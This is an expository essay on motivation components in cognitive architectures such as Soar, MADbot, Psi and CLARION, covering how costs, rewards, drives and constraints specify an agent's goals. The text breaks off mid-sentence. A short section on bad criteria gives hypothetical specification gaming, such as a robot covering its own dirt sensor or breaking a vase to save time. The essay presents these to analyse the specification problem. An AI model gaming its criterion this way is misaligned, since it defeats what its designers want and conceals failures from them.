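# Motivation components in cognitive architectures and how goals are specified for artificial agents

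## What a motivation component is and what it gives the planner

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, natural or artificial, that specifies its parts and how they interact. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the number of architectures at around three hundred and reviewed 84. The usual parts are perception, a few kinds of memory, some way of learning and some way of choosing what to do next. Many designs also have a motivation component, the part of an agent (a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) that supplies the criteria for judging its plans or their outcomes.

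Researchers have often left motivation for later. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list it with planning, memory and emotion among the competencies that intelligence might require. But to be included in their review, an architecture needed mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, but not for motivation.

An agent needs a motivation component to rank possible outcomes, because prediction alone doesn't. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) points out that a purely predictive model captures correlations between patterns. Nothing in those correlations makes one pattern better than another.

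### Predicting, scoring and choosing

In the simplest arrangement, a planner searches through possible plans, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and the motivation component scores that outcome. The planner keeps the plan with the best score. If s is the present situation, p is a plan, M(s, p) is the outcome the world model predicts, and C is the rule that assigns a cost to an outcome, then the planner looks for the p that minimizes C(M(s, p)). C is an evaluation criterion, meaning any rule that ranks plans or outcomes. A designer can, at least in principle, replace C without changing M or the search.

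An example in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) shows roughly how Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s, can plan. A robot is trying to reach another room and has no rule for choosing between the rooms next door. It uses internal models of its own actions to predict the situation after each move, then evaluates each predicted situation by how close it is to the goal room. The same process would work for any other goal room.

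Suppose a cleaning robot has two plans for the hall. Plan A takes 10 minutes and breaks nothing. Plan B takes 6 minutes because the robot cuts a corner, but it breaks one vase. The robot's world model predicts all of this correctly, including the broken vase.

If the criterion is time alone, A takes 10 minutes and B takes 6, so the planner picks B. With a penalty of k minutes for every broken vase, A's total is still 10 but B's is 6 + k, so the planner picks A only if k is above 4. If the penalty is 3, the robot still breaks the vase (9 against 10), and if it is 5, the robot goes the long way round.

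The planner and the world model never changed. The robot foresaw the breakage but chose B because its motivation component had no term for breakage. A better planner wouldn't have helped, since it might have found a plan C that takes 5 minutes and breaks two vases.

The figure of 4 minutes is an exchange rate between time and vases. Data about floors and vases can't determine the right rate, so someone who cares about the vase has to supply it. The threshold also depends on how likely the vase is to break. If plan B breaks it only one time in ten, and the robot minimises expected cost, the expected penalty is k/10 and k has to exceed 40 before the planner picks A. So a designer who settled on 5 in a hall where the shortcut always broke the vase could find the robot taking the shortcut again in a hall where it usually doesn't. The robot is right to take that chance if the vase really was worth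 five minutes, but not if the designer chose 5 only because it was big enough to work in the test.

### Goals, costs, rewards, drives and constraints

A penalty added to a running time is only one form that a criterion can take. The other forms treat the vase differently.

A goal is a represented state of affairs that the agent is trying to bring about, such as "the hall is clean". It divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that don't, and the agent can stop once it is met. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which proposes a neural-network model of goal pursuit, emphasizes that a goal representing its end state terminates itself once the agent reaches that state. But a goal can't rank two plans that both reach it. If the goal is only a clean hall, plans A and B tie, even though B breaks the vase. The designer can add the vase to the goal ("the hall is clean and the vase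 is whole"), which rules out B, but still can't specify how much the vase matters compared with the time a plan takes.

A cost is a number that the planner tries to keep small, and it can express arbitrarily fine trade-offs, like the one in the example. But the designer has to put everything on a single scale, and anything left off has a weight of zero. In LeCun's proposed architecture, a fixed cost module computes the cost.

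A reward is also a number, and it can be a cost with the sign reversed, but the agent uses it differently. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward computed by a reward function, and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. A planner has to compare actions before any reward arrives, so the agent also learns a value function, or critic, which estimates future reward or cost. The planner uses this estimate in place of the real signal. In Soar, as Laird explains, rules test features of the current state and create rewards, such as a positive one when a robot has picked up an object. The architecture adds up all the rewards on a state and uses the total to adjust its estimates for the actions that led there.

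This lets a designer reward a result without knowing how to achieve it, which is a large advantage. But the estimates are only as good as the experience they are based on. If the robot never broke anything during training, its value for a broken vase is a guess, even if the reward function includes a sensible penalty. Reinforcement learning also works the same way whether the reward comes from outside the agent or from inside it, a point that *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* takes from the researcher Andrew Barto.

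A need is a variable, such as battery charge, that the agent is designed to keep near a set level. A drive is a number that measures how urgent it is to satisfy a need or a purpose. Drives are good at expressing priorities that shift with the agent's condition, such as charging, which matters little when the battery is at 80% and a great deal at 5%. The formula in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) multiplies an importance weight by a nonlinear function of the gap between the need and its target, so that small gaps create little urgency and large ones a lot. The psychological architectures Psi and CLARION derive goals from built-in needs.

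Drives are poorly suited to representing motivations that don't come from a deficit. *Toward Computational Motivation* recounts a 1950 experiment in which monkeys worked at a complex puzzle without any specific reward, and it lists painting, travel and sport as human activities that reduce no obvious need. Psychologists have tried adding a "drive to explore", but exploring doesn't satisfy such a drive the way eating satisfies hunger. Similarly, breaking the vase doesn't change the robot's battery level, so no drive will respond to the damage unless the designer adds a need to keep furniture intact.

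A constraint rules plans out. "Break no vase" selects plan A whether A takes 10 minutes or 10 hours, because no time saving makes breaking a vase acceptable. This firmness is the reason to use a constraint, but it also causes problems. A constraint can't rank the plans it permits, and if every available plan violates it, the planner has none left. Soar's decision procedure applies symbolic preferences before numeric ones, so a rule that rejects an action removes it from consideration however high its learned value. Laird recommends combining such rules with reinforcement learning. Rules that always avoid collisions can be in place from the start, and learning then settles only the choices that remain uncertain. If the rules reject every candidate, Soar registers an impasse and has to reason its way to another option.

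Constraints don't fully remove the exchange-rate problem either. Every route through the hall carries a tiny chance of breaking a vase, so "Break no vase", read strictly, forbids them all. The designer still has to choose a number for vases, in this case an acceptable probability of breaking one.

These forms can also be converted into one another. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) treats goals as abstractions that a robot can learn from its rewards, and claims that a transformation from rewards to goals always exists. The agent in Liu et al. (2014) also has goals, but pursues them only because they are expected to add to its long-term rewards. It therefore matters whether goals or rewards are basic in a given design, because an agent of this second sort will drop a goal that is no longer expected to add to its rewards.

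### Where the robot's goals come from

So far somebody has told the robot to clean the hall. In *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011), Nick Hawes observed that a lot of research deals with how to achieve a goal, but much less with how and why an artificial agent comes to have one. Starting from a scenario about a futuristic household robot, he divided motivation into encoding drives (how the system represents its needs), generating particular goals from those drives and the current state of things, and selecting among those goals.

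Suppose the cleaning robot's designer encodes two drives, one to keep the battery charged and one to keep the floors clean. One afternoon the charge is down to 25%, there are crumbs in the kitchen and there is mud in the hall. Goal generation produces three candidates: charge the battery, clean the kitchen and clean the hall. Goal selection picks cleaning the hall. The planner compares plan A with plan B only after that goal has been selected.

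Much has been decided by then. The robot could have taken the vase into account through its drives, as a need to keep the household's things in one piece. It could also have done so in the goal it generated, which might have read "clean the hall and leave its contents as they were", or in the score for its plans, where the 5-minute penalty applies. Hawes's division is useful partly because it shows how many places there are to leave something out. Omitting a drive is probably the worst omission, because the agent will then never generate a goal about what that drive would have covered.

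*La VIDA* (Addison, 2026) presents an agent that looks for goals that have high utility and agree with its motivations, and whose motivation system adjusts as the agent gains experience. Addison compared the average utility of the goals the agent achieved with and without the motivation system, and the results suggest that the motivated version pursues more useful goals. This is encouraging, but the comparison assumes that the utility measure is right, and in the vase example the problem was the measure itself.

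### Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model

Laird calls Soar and ACT-R the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, and both mostly leave the first two of Hawes's problems to the modeller. Soar has no predefined structure for goals and keeps them in working memory, the short-term store that also holds the agent's picture of its situation. In Laird's blocks-world example, the agent must build a tower at a certain spot. One rule proposes moving a block onto the table, and another can reject the move if the block is already part of the tower. The modeller specifies the tower and writes the rules. The standard version of Soar has no built-in intrinsic reward (reward that comes from the agent rather than the task), although an experimental version derived one from appraisal theory, which explains emotions as evaluations of what an event means for the person.

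Even the most flexible Soar agents follow this pattern. Rosie, which learns new tasks from instructions in ordinary language, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, but the instructor supplies the goal of each one along with the legal moves.

ACT-R, which researchers use mainly to model human thinking, keeps the current goal in a dedicated buffer. Jones, Lebiere and Crossman (2007) give a rule from an ACT-R model of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. When the goal buffer already holds the goal of moving a tower, with a disk and a peg filled in, the rule looks up the next smallest disk. The rule doesn't include a reason for wanting to move the tower. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* criticizes goal buffers on this point, because their contents can bias the rest of the system towards relevant information but have no specific connection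 to intrinsic motivations.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, note that participants in most psychology experiments follow objectives set by the experimenter, and that researchers tend to ignore the goals participants already had. A model of someone solving a puzzle in a laboratory can therefore start with the goal in place, as the person did. Leaving out where the goal came from matters only when the model is supposed to represent a whole mind.

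The Common Model of Cognition, first published in 2017, is an abstract statement of what researchers agree a humanlike mind must contain. It includes working memory, long-term memories for skills and for facts, perception and motor control, but no motivation module. The proposals that come closest to adding one are framed as proposals about emotion. *Emotion in the Common Model of Cognition* (Larue, West and colleagues, 2018) is a first attempt, explicitly not presented as a consensus. Its survey of existing systems includes Sigma, an architecture that computes a "desirability" from the difference between the current state and the goal. This signal is useful, but it takes a goal as input, so it can't supply the goal.

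A 2022 workshop got somewhat further. According to *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition* (2023), participants reached some agreement that emotion works in parallel with the rest of the mind, evaluating how threatening or desirable things are, both in the world and within the agent. In *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024) developed this into two new modules. One monitors the other modules for things like surprise and familiarity. The other, the emotion module, combines such assessments with signals from the body and from perception, and it can change how the rest of the system operates. One possible effect they mention is that emotions may yield rewards for reinforcement learning, in which case the emotion module would serve much of the function of a motivation component. They consulted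 the workshop's attendees twice by email but couldn't get a consensus, so the extension remains a proposal.

In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) address reasoning about one's own reasoning. They add no motivation module, though they allow that working memory might carry assessments of desirability or "intrinsic pleasantness". In one of their examples, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in the refrigerator, opening and shutting the door for every item. The instructor who gave it the job also told it to improve, so it works out by itself how to avoid the repetition.

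Other recent work finds the same gap. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that the origin of goals is the least specified part of task-oriented architectures. *Unified Mind Model* (2025) proposes a "Driver System" to make agents autonomous, but simplifies it to automated goal management on the grounds that a humanlike motivation system would be too complex.

### Bad criteria, and the assumption behind swapping them

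The designer's objective is what the people who build or use an agent want from it. The specification problem is how to write or teach criteria that an agent can pursue to achieve that objective. Two ways of failing at this have standard names.

Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated criterion in a way the designer did not want. The robot that breaks a vase to save four minutes is a mild example, and a more blatant one would be a robot that covers its own dirt sensor.

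Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent's learned values differ from the reward function in situations unlike its training. A robot trained only in houses with dark dirt might learn to value removing dark patches, and then scrub a black rug while ignoring spilled flour.

Rewriting the criterion fixes the vase. It may do nothing for the rug, because the reward function there could have been right all along.

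The vase example also assumes that one can change the criterion at will and leave the rest of the agent as capable as before. The general form of this assumption is that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. In the notation above, C can be nearly anything, however good M and the search become. If the thesis is true, making an agent smarter gives no assurance about what it will use its intelligence for.

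One objection to treating motivation as a separate component is that goals also affect other parts of cognition. Molinaro and Collins review evidence that a person's goal affects how they represent a situation, which actions they consider and which outcomes they find rewarding. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race, who see different things in it and consider different moves. In one experiment they cite, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same moving dots, and the response in the prefrontal cortex depended on the task. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and their neural responses reflected how useful an object was for that purpose as well as what the object was.

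If artificial agents that learn are anything like this, their world models can't be used with just any criterion. A robot that learned its model of the hall when only time counted may never have learned to represent vases. Adding a penalty for breaking one, whether 5 minutes or 500, would then change nothing, because no predicted outcome would include a broken vase.

This seems to be a better objection to swapping criteria than to the thesis. The thesis is about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible, and the robot could presumably learn a new model under the new criterion and become just as capable. But a designer who wants to correct an agent that has finished learning can't assume the swap will work, because the new term only works if the agent can predict what the term penalises.

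## A Mars rover planner with motivations outside and inside the planner

In classical AI planning, a user supplies the goals, and the planner finds a sequence of actions that achieves them, then stops. Coddington et al. (2005), in *MADbot*, pointed out that this doesn't suit a robot that must run on its own for long periods. A Mars rover has only limited contact with ground control. Once it finishes its list of tasks, it sits idle until somebody sends another, and it won't recharge its battery unless somebody put that on the list.

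The robot MADbot (short for "Motivated And Goal Directed Robot") generates some of its own goals. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* works through two ways of doing this on a small Mars rover problem. One keeps the motivations in a separate component that passes goals to the planner. The other writes the motivations into the planner's description of what the rover can do.

### The rover's motivations

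Each motivation has a name, a value and an importance. The value follows some variable in the rover's state, such as its battery charge, so it changes whenever the rover acts. When the value crosses a threshold, the motivation triggers a goal. The importance is meant to settle conflicts, so that a rover with a low battery recharges before it photographs an interesting object nearby.

| Motivation | What it monitors | Trigger | Result |
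|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge (100 when full) | Below 40 | Goal to recharge |
| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Goal to take a panorama |
| Communicate image data | Free storage (30 when empty) | Below 10 | Goal to send images to the lander |
| Relocalise | Distance since the rover last fixed its position | Above 60 | Goal to fix its position again |
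| Safety | Whether actions succeed | An action fails | Goal to reach a safe state |
| Replan | Length of the current action and plan | A long wait with many actions left | No goal, but the planner looks for a better plan |

Satisfying one motivation often works against another. A panorama uses 5 units of storage, which brings the next trip to the lander closer, and the next panorama comes closer to being due while the rover recharges.

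### Motivations outside the planner

When the motivation component is separate from the planner, the rover works in a loop. The component checks the state variables and sends any new goals to the planner, which adapts the current plan to include them. The rover carries out the plan one action at a time. After each action it updates its estimate of its own state, which changes its motivations. The planner's description of a drive includes its start, end and duration, but not the battery charge it uses.

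In Coddington's example, the rover starts at waypoint 1 with a full battery and two goals from the science team, to photograph objective 2 (from waypoint 4) and objective 3 (from waypoint 8). By the time it has taken the first photograph, 116 units of time have passed without a panorama. This exceeds the threshold of 100, so the motivation component issues a goal and the planner puts a panorama at the front of the remaining plan. The rover takes the panorama and sets off for waypoint 8 via waypoints 5 and 3. When it reaches waypoint 3, its charge has fallen to 30, which triggers the recharge goal.

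The rover has just passed the recharge point at waypoint 5 with exactly 40 units, which is not below the threshold of 40. Coddington reports that the planner often leaves a new goal until the end of the plan. If it did so here, the rover would first go on to waypoint 8 and photograph objective 3. It would then have 15 units left, but it needs 20 to return to waypoint 5.

The rover's battery problem is similar to that of the cleaning robot whose world model had no vases in it. The motivation component tracks the charge, but the planner can't predict it, so the planner can produce a plan that runs the battery flat. Coddington suggests two remedies for further study, setting more cautious thresholds and making the planner deal with motivated goals as soon as possible. A threshold of 50 would have triggered the goal at waypoint 5. But that threshold works because of where the chargers are on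 this map, and another route could need a different one.

The advantage of this design is that the rover's motivations keep producing goals indefinitely after it has taken both photographs, whether or not ground control is in touch. MADbot has a component for choosing among those goals when there isn't time for all of them, which was the last of the three problems in Hawes's framework, but Coddington left its workings to later research.

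### Motivations inside the planner

The other design takes the four motivations whose values the planner can predict and turns them into conditions on actions. Before a drive can go into the plan, it has to meet three extra conditions:

- charge now − charge the drive uses ≥ 40
- time since the last panorama + time the drive takes ≤ 100
- distance since the last position fix + length of the drive ≤ 60

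Suppose the rover is again at waypoint 5 with 40 units. Driving to waypoint 3 would use 10 and leave 30, which the motivation, now acting as a constraint, doesn't allow. The planner therefore has to add a recharge before the drive, and the rover is already at a charger. No separate component has to issue a recharge goal.

This solves the flat battery problem, but it makes planning much harder. Coddington gave the problem to three planners. Metric-FF reported that it could find no plan, and LPG-td ran out of time after 30 minutes. SGPlan found a plan that stayed within the limits but contained redundant actions. Metric-FF and LPG-td succeeded quickly when only one or two of the motivations were inside the planner.

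The result also depended on the map. When Coddington removed the charger at waypoint 5, SGPlan couldn't find a plan unless each recharge supplied more energy. A human driver might let the charge dip to 35 for one leg, since the rover doesn't stop until its charge reaches zero. The planner can't do this because 40, which used to be a reminder to recharge, is now a hard limit.

A rover built this way also does nothing unless somebody gives it a goal, because the constraints prevent problems during a task but don't supply the task itself. Safety and replan have to stay outside the planner in any case, because the planner can't predict events such as an action failing.

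Coddington proposes a compromise that sorts the motivations by how bad it is to neglect them. A rover with a flat battery is stuck for good, and one that has lost track of its position can't act effectively, so Coddington puts the motivations concerning battery charge and position inside the planner. The motivations concerning storage and panoramas stay outside and generate goals, because a rover with full storage only overwrites old images and a late panorama does little harm. This seems to me like sensible engineering, but Coddington reports no trial of it.

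### An agent that adds up rewards

In both designs the thresholds discard information, so the planner treats a charge of 41 and a charge of 100 the same until a limit applies. In *A Motivation Based Planning and Execution Framework*, Coddington and Luck (2004) had earlier let an agent's context, including its motivations, affect which plan it selected as well as which goals it generated. In *Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, Liu and Schubert (2015) went further and built an agent that pursues no goal for its own sake.

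The agent, called ME for "Motivated Explorer", lives in a simulated town with five locations. In the main experiments it looks three actions ahead, considering up to five options at the first step, four at the second and three at the third. For each sequence, it adds up the rewards and penalties for the actions and the states they lead to. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what has changed, and plans again. Many of the rewards are formulas. Drinking earns four times ME's thirst level, and walking earns 5 minus its fatigue, so ME loses points by walking when its fatigue is above 5. Answering a user's question earns 10, and reaching a state where the user knows the answer earns another 50. ME answers questions only because it earns rewards like these, and it will put a question off if something else scores higher.

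This can change a decision. Suppose a rover with the goal of photographing a distant objective comes across an unusual rock. A photograph of the objective is worth 30 points, and one of the rock is worth 12. Each unit of charge used subtracts one point. Reaching and photographing the objective takes 25 units on firm ground or 35 on soft sand, and photographing the rock takes 5.

| Plan | Total on firm ground | Total on soft sand |
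|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 − 35 = −5 |
| Rock, then objective | 42 − 30 = 12 | 42 − 40 = 2 |
| Rock only | 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 5 = 7 |

A planner looking for the shortest plan that meets the goal picks "objective only" on either surface. On firm ground, a planner that adds up rewards stops for the rock, but on soft sand it abandons the objective. Whether it should do so depends on whether a reward of 30 accurately reflected the photograph's value. If the science team needed the photograph almost regardless of what it took to get it, the goal described what they wanted better than the reward did.

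Liu and Schubert's results favour the reward-adding agent, though by less than the totals suggest. Over ten runs of 40 steps, ME averaged 1,260.85 points, against −627.65 when it chose its actions at random. Liu and Schubert also made a version that cared only about eating pasta it had cooked itself, but they had to distort the rewards ME expected, leaving it "deluded", in their word, about what its actions were worth. This version averaged 193 points, according to their 2011 draft, *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*. But a typical pasta run ended after about 14 actions, so it is fairer to compare points per action, which were roughly 14 for the pasta version and 32 for ME. The experiment is decent evidence that looking ahead and taking opportunities earns more reward, but like Addison's comparison, it assumes its measure of success.

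An agent like this also has no particular commitment to finishing what it starts. In the run that the draft prints in full, ME takes three swimming lessons, walks back and forth between the gym and the school, and never swims. The agent has no natural reason to stop either, so when Liu and Schubert used the same framework to solve the Towers of Hanoi, they added a "do nothing" action worth one point, available only once every disk was in place.

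### Motivations as the source of goals

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) gives a more general account of motivation. Greed, for example, isn't a goal, because it doesn't describe a state of affairs that an agent could bring about. But it can give an agent a reason to form a goal, such as robbing a bank, if the agent's other motivations permit. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative" because they don't come from a further goal.

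They use motivation to define autonomy. In their terms, an agent is any object that serves a goal, so a cup holding Anne's tea is Anne's agent. An autonomous agent has motivations and can generate its own goals. Anyone can use a cup, but Bill can't get Anne to help him move a table unless helping suits her motivations. When goals are passed from one agent to another, the first must therefore come from somebody who has motivations. A rover whose planner contains only constraints is closer to the cup, since all its goals come from other people.

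In Luck and d'Inverno's account, an autonomous agent keeps a store of possible goals. It works out how much each set of goals would benefit its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the set with the largest benefit. It can drop goals by the same rule. Luck and d'Inverno specify that the benefit is a number but leave the formula open, and choosing that formula is most of the problem of specifying the agent's goals. The store also limits which goals the agent can adopt, because the agent can't generate new ones.

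Full autonomy in this sense would also make a rover less useful, because it would accept the science team's request only when the request served its own motivations. MADbot avoids this by accepting outside goals directly, alongside the ones it generates.

### What separation buys and what it costs

A separate motivation component is easy to inspect. If the rover interrupts a drive to recharge, an engineer can find the reason in two numbers, a charge of 30 and a threshold of 40. To explain one of ME's choices, the engineer would have to review the sums for the competing sequences.

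It is also easy to replace. Morignot and Hayes-Roth, in *Why does an Agent Act*, gave an office robot five motivations adapted from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs: keeping its battery charged, staying safe, helping others, finishing its own jobs and exploring. The robot rates each possible reasoning step k by

R(k) = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ(k)

where wᵢ is the weight of motivation i, sᵢ is its current strength and rᵢ(k) is the relevance of the step's goal to it. The weights form a "motivational profile", which the designer can set in advance. Putting learning above physical needs gives what they call a "starving artist", and putting achievement above safety gives a "tank on a battlefield".

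The robot can also change its own profile, for instance by giving more weight to its battery in a building with few electrical outlets. In early trials, it interrupted an errand to recharge and then resumed the errand. But Morignot and Hayes-Roth acknowledge that a profile that works in one environment may work badly in another, and that judging profiles requires an external measure of performance. The robot can't use its current weights as that measure, because it already acts correctly according to them.

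When motivation is separated from planning, the planner can't make trade-offs involving information that the motivation component doesn't pass on. ME's rewards can also be replaced, and Liu and Schubert turned it into a pasta-seeker by changing them, but its planner receives every number and can weigh hunger against fatigue. MADbot's planner receives only "recharge", with no indication of how urgent that is or what would be worth giving up for it.

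One could send a measure of worth along with each goal. Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, in *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals*, observe that all-or-nothing goals give an agent no way to value a state that only partly satisfies them, and they propose attaching a worth to goal states and to states that come close. In *Towards motivation-based decisions for worth goals* (2003), they have the motivations set that worth. This would help a planner choose between recharging and taking a photograph once it had both goals. It wouldn't have helped the rover at waypoint 5, because with 40 units of charge the rover did not yet have a recharge goal.

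## Psi and CLARION, which derive goals from built-in needs

Psi and CLARION are two architectures from psychology in which a designer writes a list of basic needs and the agent forms its goals from the state of those needs. Both represent motivation as a number that grows as the agent's condition gets worse. In MADbot, by contrast, the motivation to conserve energy had no effect at 40 units of charge and its full effect at 39.

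The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg have worked on Psi for over forty years. Joscha Bach extended it into the MicroPsi architecture. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his colleagues developed CLARION. The lists of needs in Psi and CLARION both come from human psychology.

### Needs and urges in Psi

*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) simulates Psi agents with five basic needs each. It compares a need to a storage tank with a current value and a set value. Any gap between the two values produces an urge, a signal proportional to the gap, and the agent acts to reduce that gap. If the rover's battery had a set value of 100, its urge to recharge would already have been at 60% of the maximum at waypoint 5, when the rover was still next to the charger.

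*Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* describes MicroPsi's physiological, social and cognitive needs. The physiological needs include food, water and physical integrity. The main social need is affiliation, which other agents satisfy through signs of acceptance such as a smile. Bach (2015), in *MicroPsi FutureAI Spring 2016*, lists competency and uncertainty reduction as cognitive needs, which give an agent reasons to practise skills and explore unfamiliar places. An agent that needs to reduce uncertainty would have a reason to start on the puzzle that the monkeys worked at without a reward, and should lose interest once it understands how the puzzle works.

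An urge doesn't specify a goal. A thirsty agent that has never drunk anything can't know that a well would help. It learns this from two more signals, pleasure when a need moves towards its set value and displeasure when it moves away. These signals link the urge to the situations that satisfied or frustrated it, so that thirst later makes the well a goal. The agent therefore learns its goals from experience, based on needs that the designer built in.

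Because these signals respond to changes, their relative size matters. Suppose the agent's water level drops from 80 to 40 and the agent then drinks until it is back at 80. With equal weights, the total is −40 + 40 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by letting itself get thirsty. If the designer gives displeasure half the weight of pleasure, the total is −20 + 40 = 20, and the agent could learn to put off drinking.

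### Selecting a motive and keeping it

In Psi, a motive is an urge together with a goal that would satisfy it. Several needs are usually unmet at once, so the agent multiplies the strength of each urge by its chance of satisfying it. Suppose hunger has a strength of 0.7 but the agent has only a 50% chance of finding food, while thirst has a strength of 0.5 and the well has a 90% chance of holding water. Hunger scores 0.35 and thirst 0.45, so the agent goes to the well.

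By the halfway point, its hunger has grown to 0.95, which scores 0.475. An agent that always followed the highest score would turn round, then turn round again as its thirst grew, and might never eat or drink. (Liu and Schubert's ME had a similar lack of commitment.) MicroPsi prevents this by giving the current motive a bonus called the selection threshold. With a bonus of 0.1, hunger has to score more than 0.55 before the agent gives up on the well.

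The selection threshold is one of MicroPsi's modulators, settings that change how the agent thinks. Arousal affects how quickly the agent processes information and how ready it is to act. The resolution level affects how much detail it perceives and how thoroughly it plans. Another modulator affects how often it checks its surroundings. Anna Mikeda and Ben Goertzel write in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* that needs determine what an agent pursues and modulators determine how.

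The separation isn't complete, though. Raising the selection threshold can change which motive the agent acts on. And if a low battery reduced the cleaning robot's resolution level, the robot might plan its shortcut through the hall without predicting that the vase would break. Its need to keep the furniture intact would be as strong as before but wouldn't affect the plan. To know what such an agent will do, a designer has to test it when its needs are urgent as well as when they are satisfied.

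### CLARION's drives

CLARION has four subsystems. One selects actions, one holds general knowledge, one handles motivation, and a metacognitive subsystem monitors and adjusts the other three. Each subsystem has an implicit level that reacts automatically and an explicit level that uses rules or symbols. In the motivational subsystem, drives are implicit and goals are explicit. Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time.

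In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, Wilson, Helie and Sun describe two groups of built-in drives. The low-level drives are mostly physiological, such as those for food, water, sleep, reproduction and avoiding danger. The high-level drives are mostly social: affiliation, dominance, achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (wanting to be like others), fairness, honor, nurturance, conservation and curiosity. The weight of each drive varies from person to person.

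Brooks, Wilson and Sun (2012), in *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, calculate the strength of a drive d as

strength_d = gain_d × stimulus_d × deficit_d + baseline_d

The deficit is how much the agent lacks something, or how disposed it is to feel the lack. The stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to the drive. The gain is a fixed weight, and the baseline is the drive's strength when the stimulus or deficit is zero. *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024) uses the shorter formula stimulus × deficit, which is equivalent to setting every gain to 1 and every baseline to 0.

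In Psi the urge depends on the gap alone. Including the stimulus lets a CLARION agent take opportunities, so a slightly hungry agent might eat because there is food on the table. But multiplying the stimulus by the deficit also means that when there is no food in sight, a starving agent's drive to eat falls to its baseline, and it has little reason to go and look for food. The formula that Wilson and colleagues give for food avoids this:

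strength of food drive = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

The first term inside the brackets keeps the drive going when there is nothing to eat nearby.

### A choice between eating and company

Suppose a CLARION agent has a food deficit of 0.6 and an affiliation deficit of 0.5. There is almost no food around (stimulus 0.2), but a friend has just dropped by (stimulus 0.8). The example that Wilson and colleagues give for affiliation has a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20, so the drives are:

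- food: 0.95 × max(0.18, 0.12) = 0.17
- affiliation: 0.50 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.40

Then somebody brings in a pizza, which raises the food stimulus to 0.9. The food drive rises to 0.95 × 0.54 = 0.51 and becomes the stronger drive, although the agent is no hungrier than before.

The metacognitive subsystem uses the drives to set a goal. It multiplies each drive's strength by the goal's relevance to that drive and adds up the results. With some invented relevance values, the pizza changes the ranking as follows:

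| Goal | Relevance to food | Relevance to affiliation | Strength before pizza | Strength after pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat alone | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Chat | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Eat with the friend | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

After the pizza arrives, eating together is the strongest goal because it serves both drives. Wilson and colleagues call this method "balance of interests" and prefer it to a winner-take-all method, in which the agent pursues the goal that best serves its strongest drive. With these numbers, the agent would eat alone under winner-take-all.

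CLARION draws a goal at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(strength/τ), so a stronger goal is more likely to be chosen, but the strongest isn't always chosen. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If τ is 0.1, the agent eats with its friend 75% of the time, eats alone 19% and chats without eating 6%.

These constants give odd results in extreme cases. If the agent is starving (deficit 1) and there is no food in sight, its food drive is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. That is still below 0.40, so the agent will choose chatting over looking for food about three times out of four. It stops favouring chat only when company has reduced its affiliation deficit to about 0.21. Wilson and colleagues offer the constants as examples, and a modeller could pick better ones. But any set of constants implies some trade-off between hunger and company, just as the cleaning robot's penalty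 implied one between minutes and vases.

### From satisfaction to reward

A reinforcement learner needs a reward, but the world only changes state after the agent acts. Wilson and colleagues explain that CLARION's metacognitive subsystem computes the reward by evaluating how well the new state satisfies the current goal, given the active drives. The result can be yes or no, or a matter of degree.

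Learning then spreads the credit to earlier actions, as in Soar, so a hungry agent comes to value walking to the canteen as well as eating there.

In Psi, the reward comes directly from the change in the need. CLARION's reward also depends on a goal, which the designer can specify wrongly. If the module treats "get food" as satisfied when the agent has a full plate, the agent gets its reward without eating.

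Researchers using CLARION don't always derive the reward from drives. Brooks and colleagues modelled people doing a simulated air traffic control task, and gave their agents a reward of 1 for landing a plane, 0.2 for an incorrect move and 0 for a crash. They added rewards of 0.6 to 0.9 for moving planes closer to the runway, because participants probably saw this as progress. That is reasonable for a model of people who knew they were supposed to land planes, but it means the modellers wrote the criterion the agents learned from.

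### How CLARION compares with human data

Wilson and colleagues used a drive to simulate an experiment on stereotyping by Lambert and colleagues (2003). Participants saw a black or white face, then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Some answered in private, while others expected an audience. The experimenters estimated people's control over their responses by taking the rate of correct answers when the face and object matched the stereotype and subtracting the rate of stereotyped errors when they didn't. Control was about 0.60 in private but 0.53 when people expected an audience.

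In the simulation, the audience acts as a stimulus for the honor drive, and the deficit represents the person's general level of anxiety. The strength x of the drive then determines how likely the agent is to use its explicit rules, according to the curve

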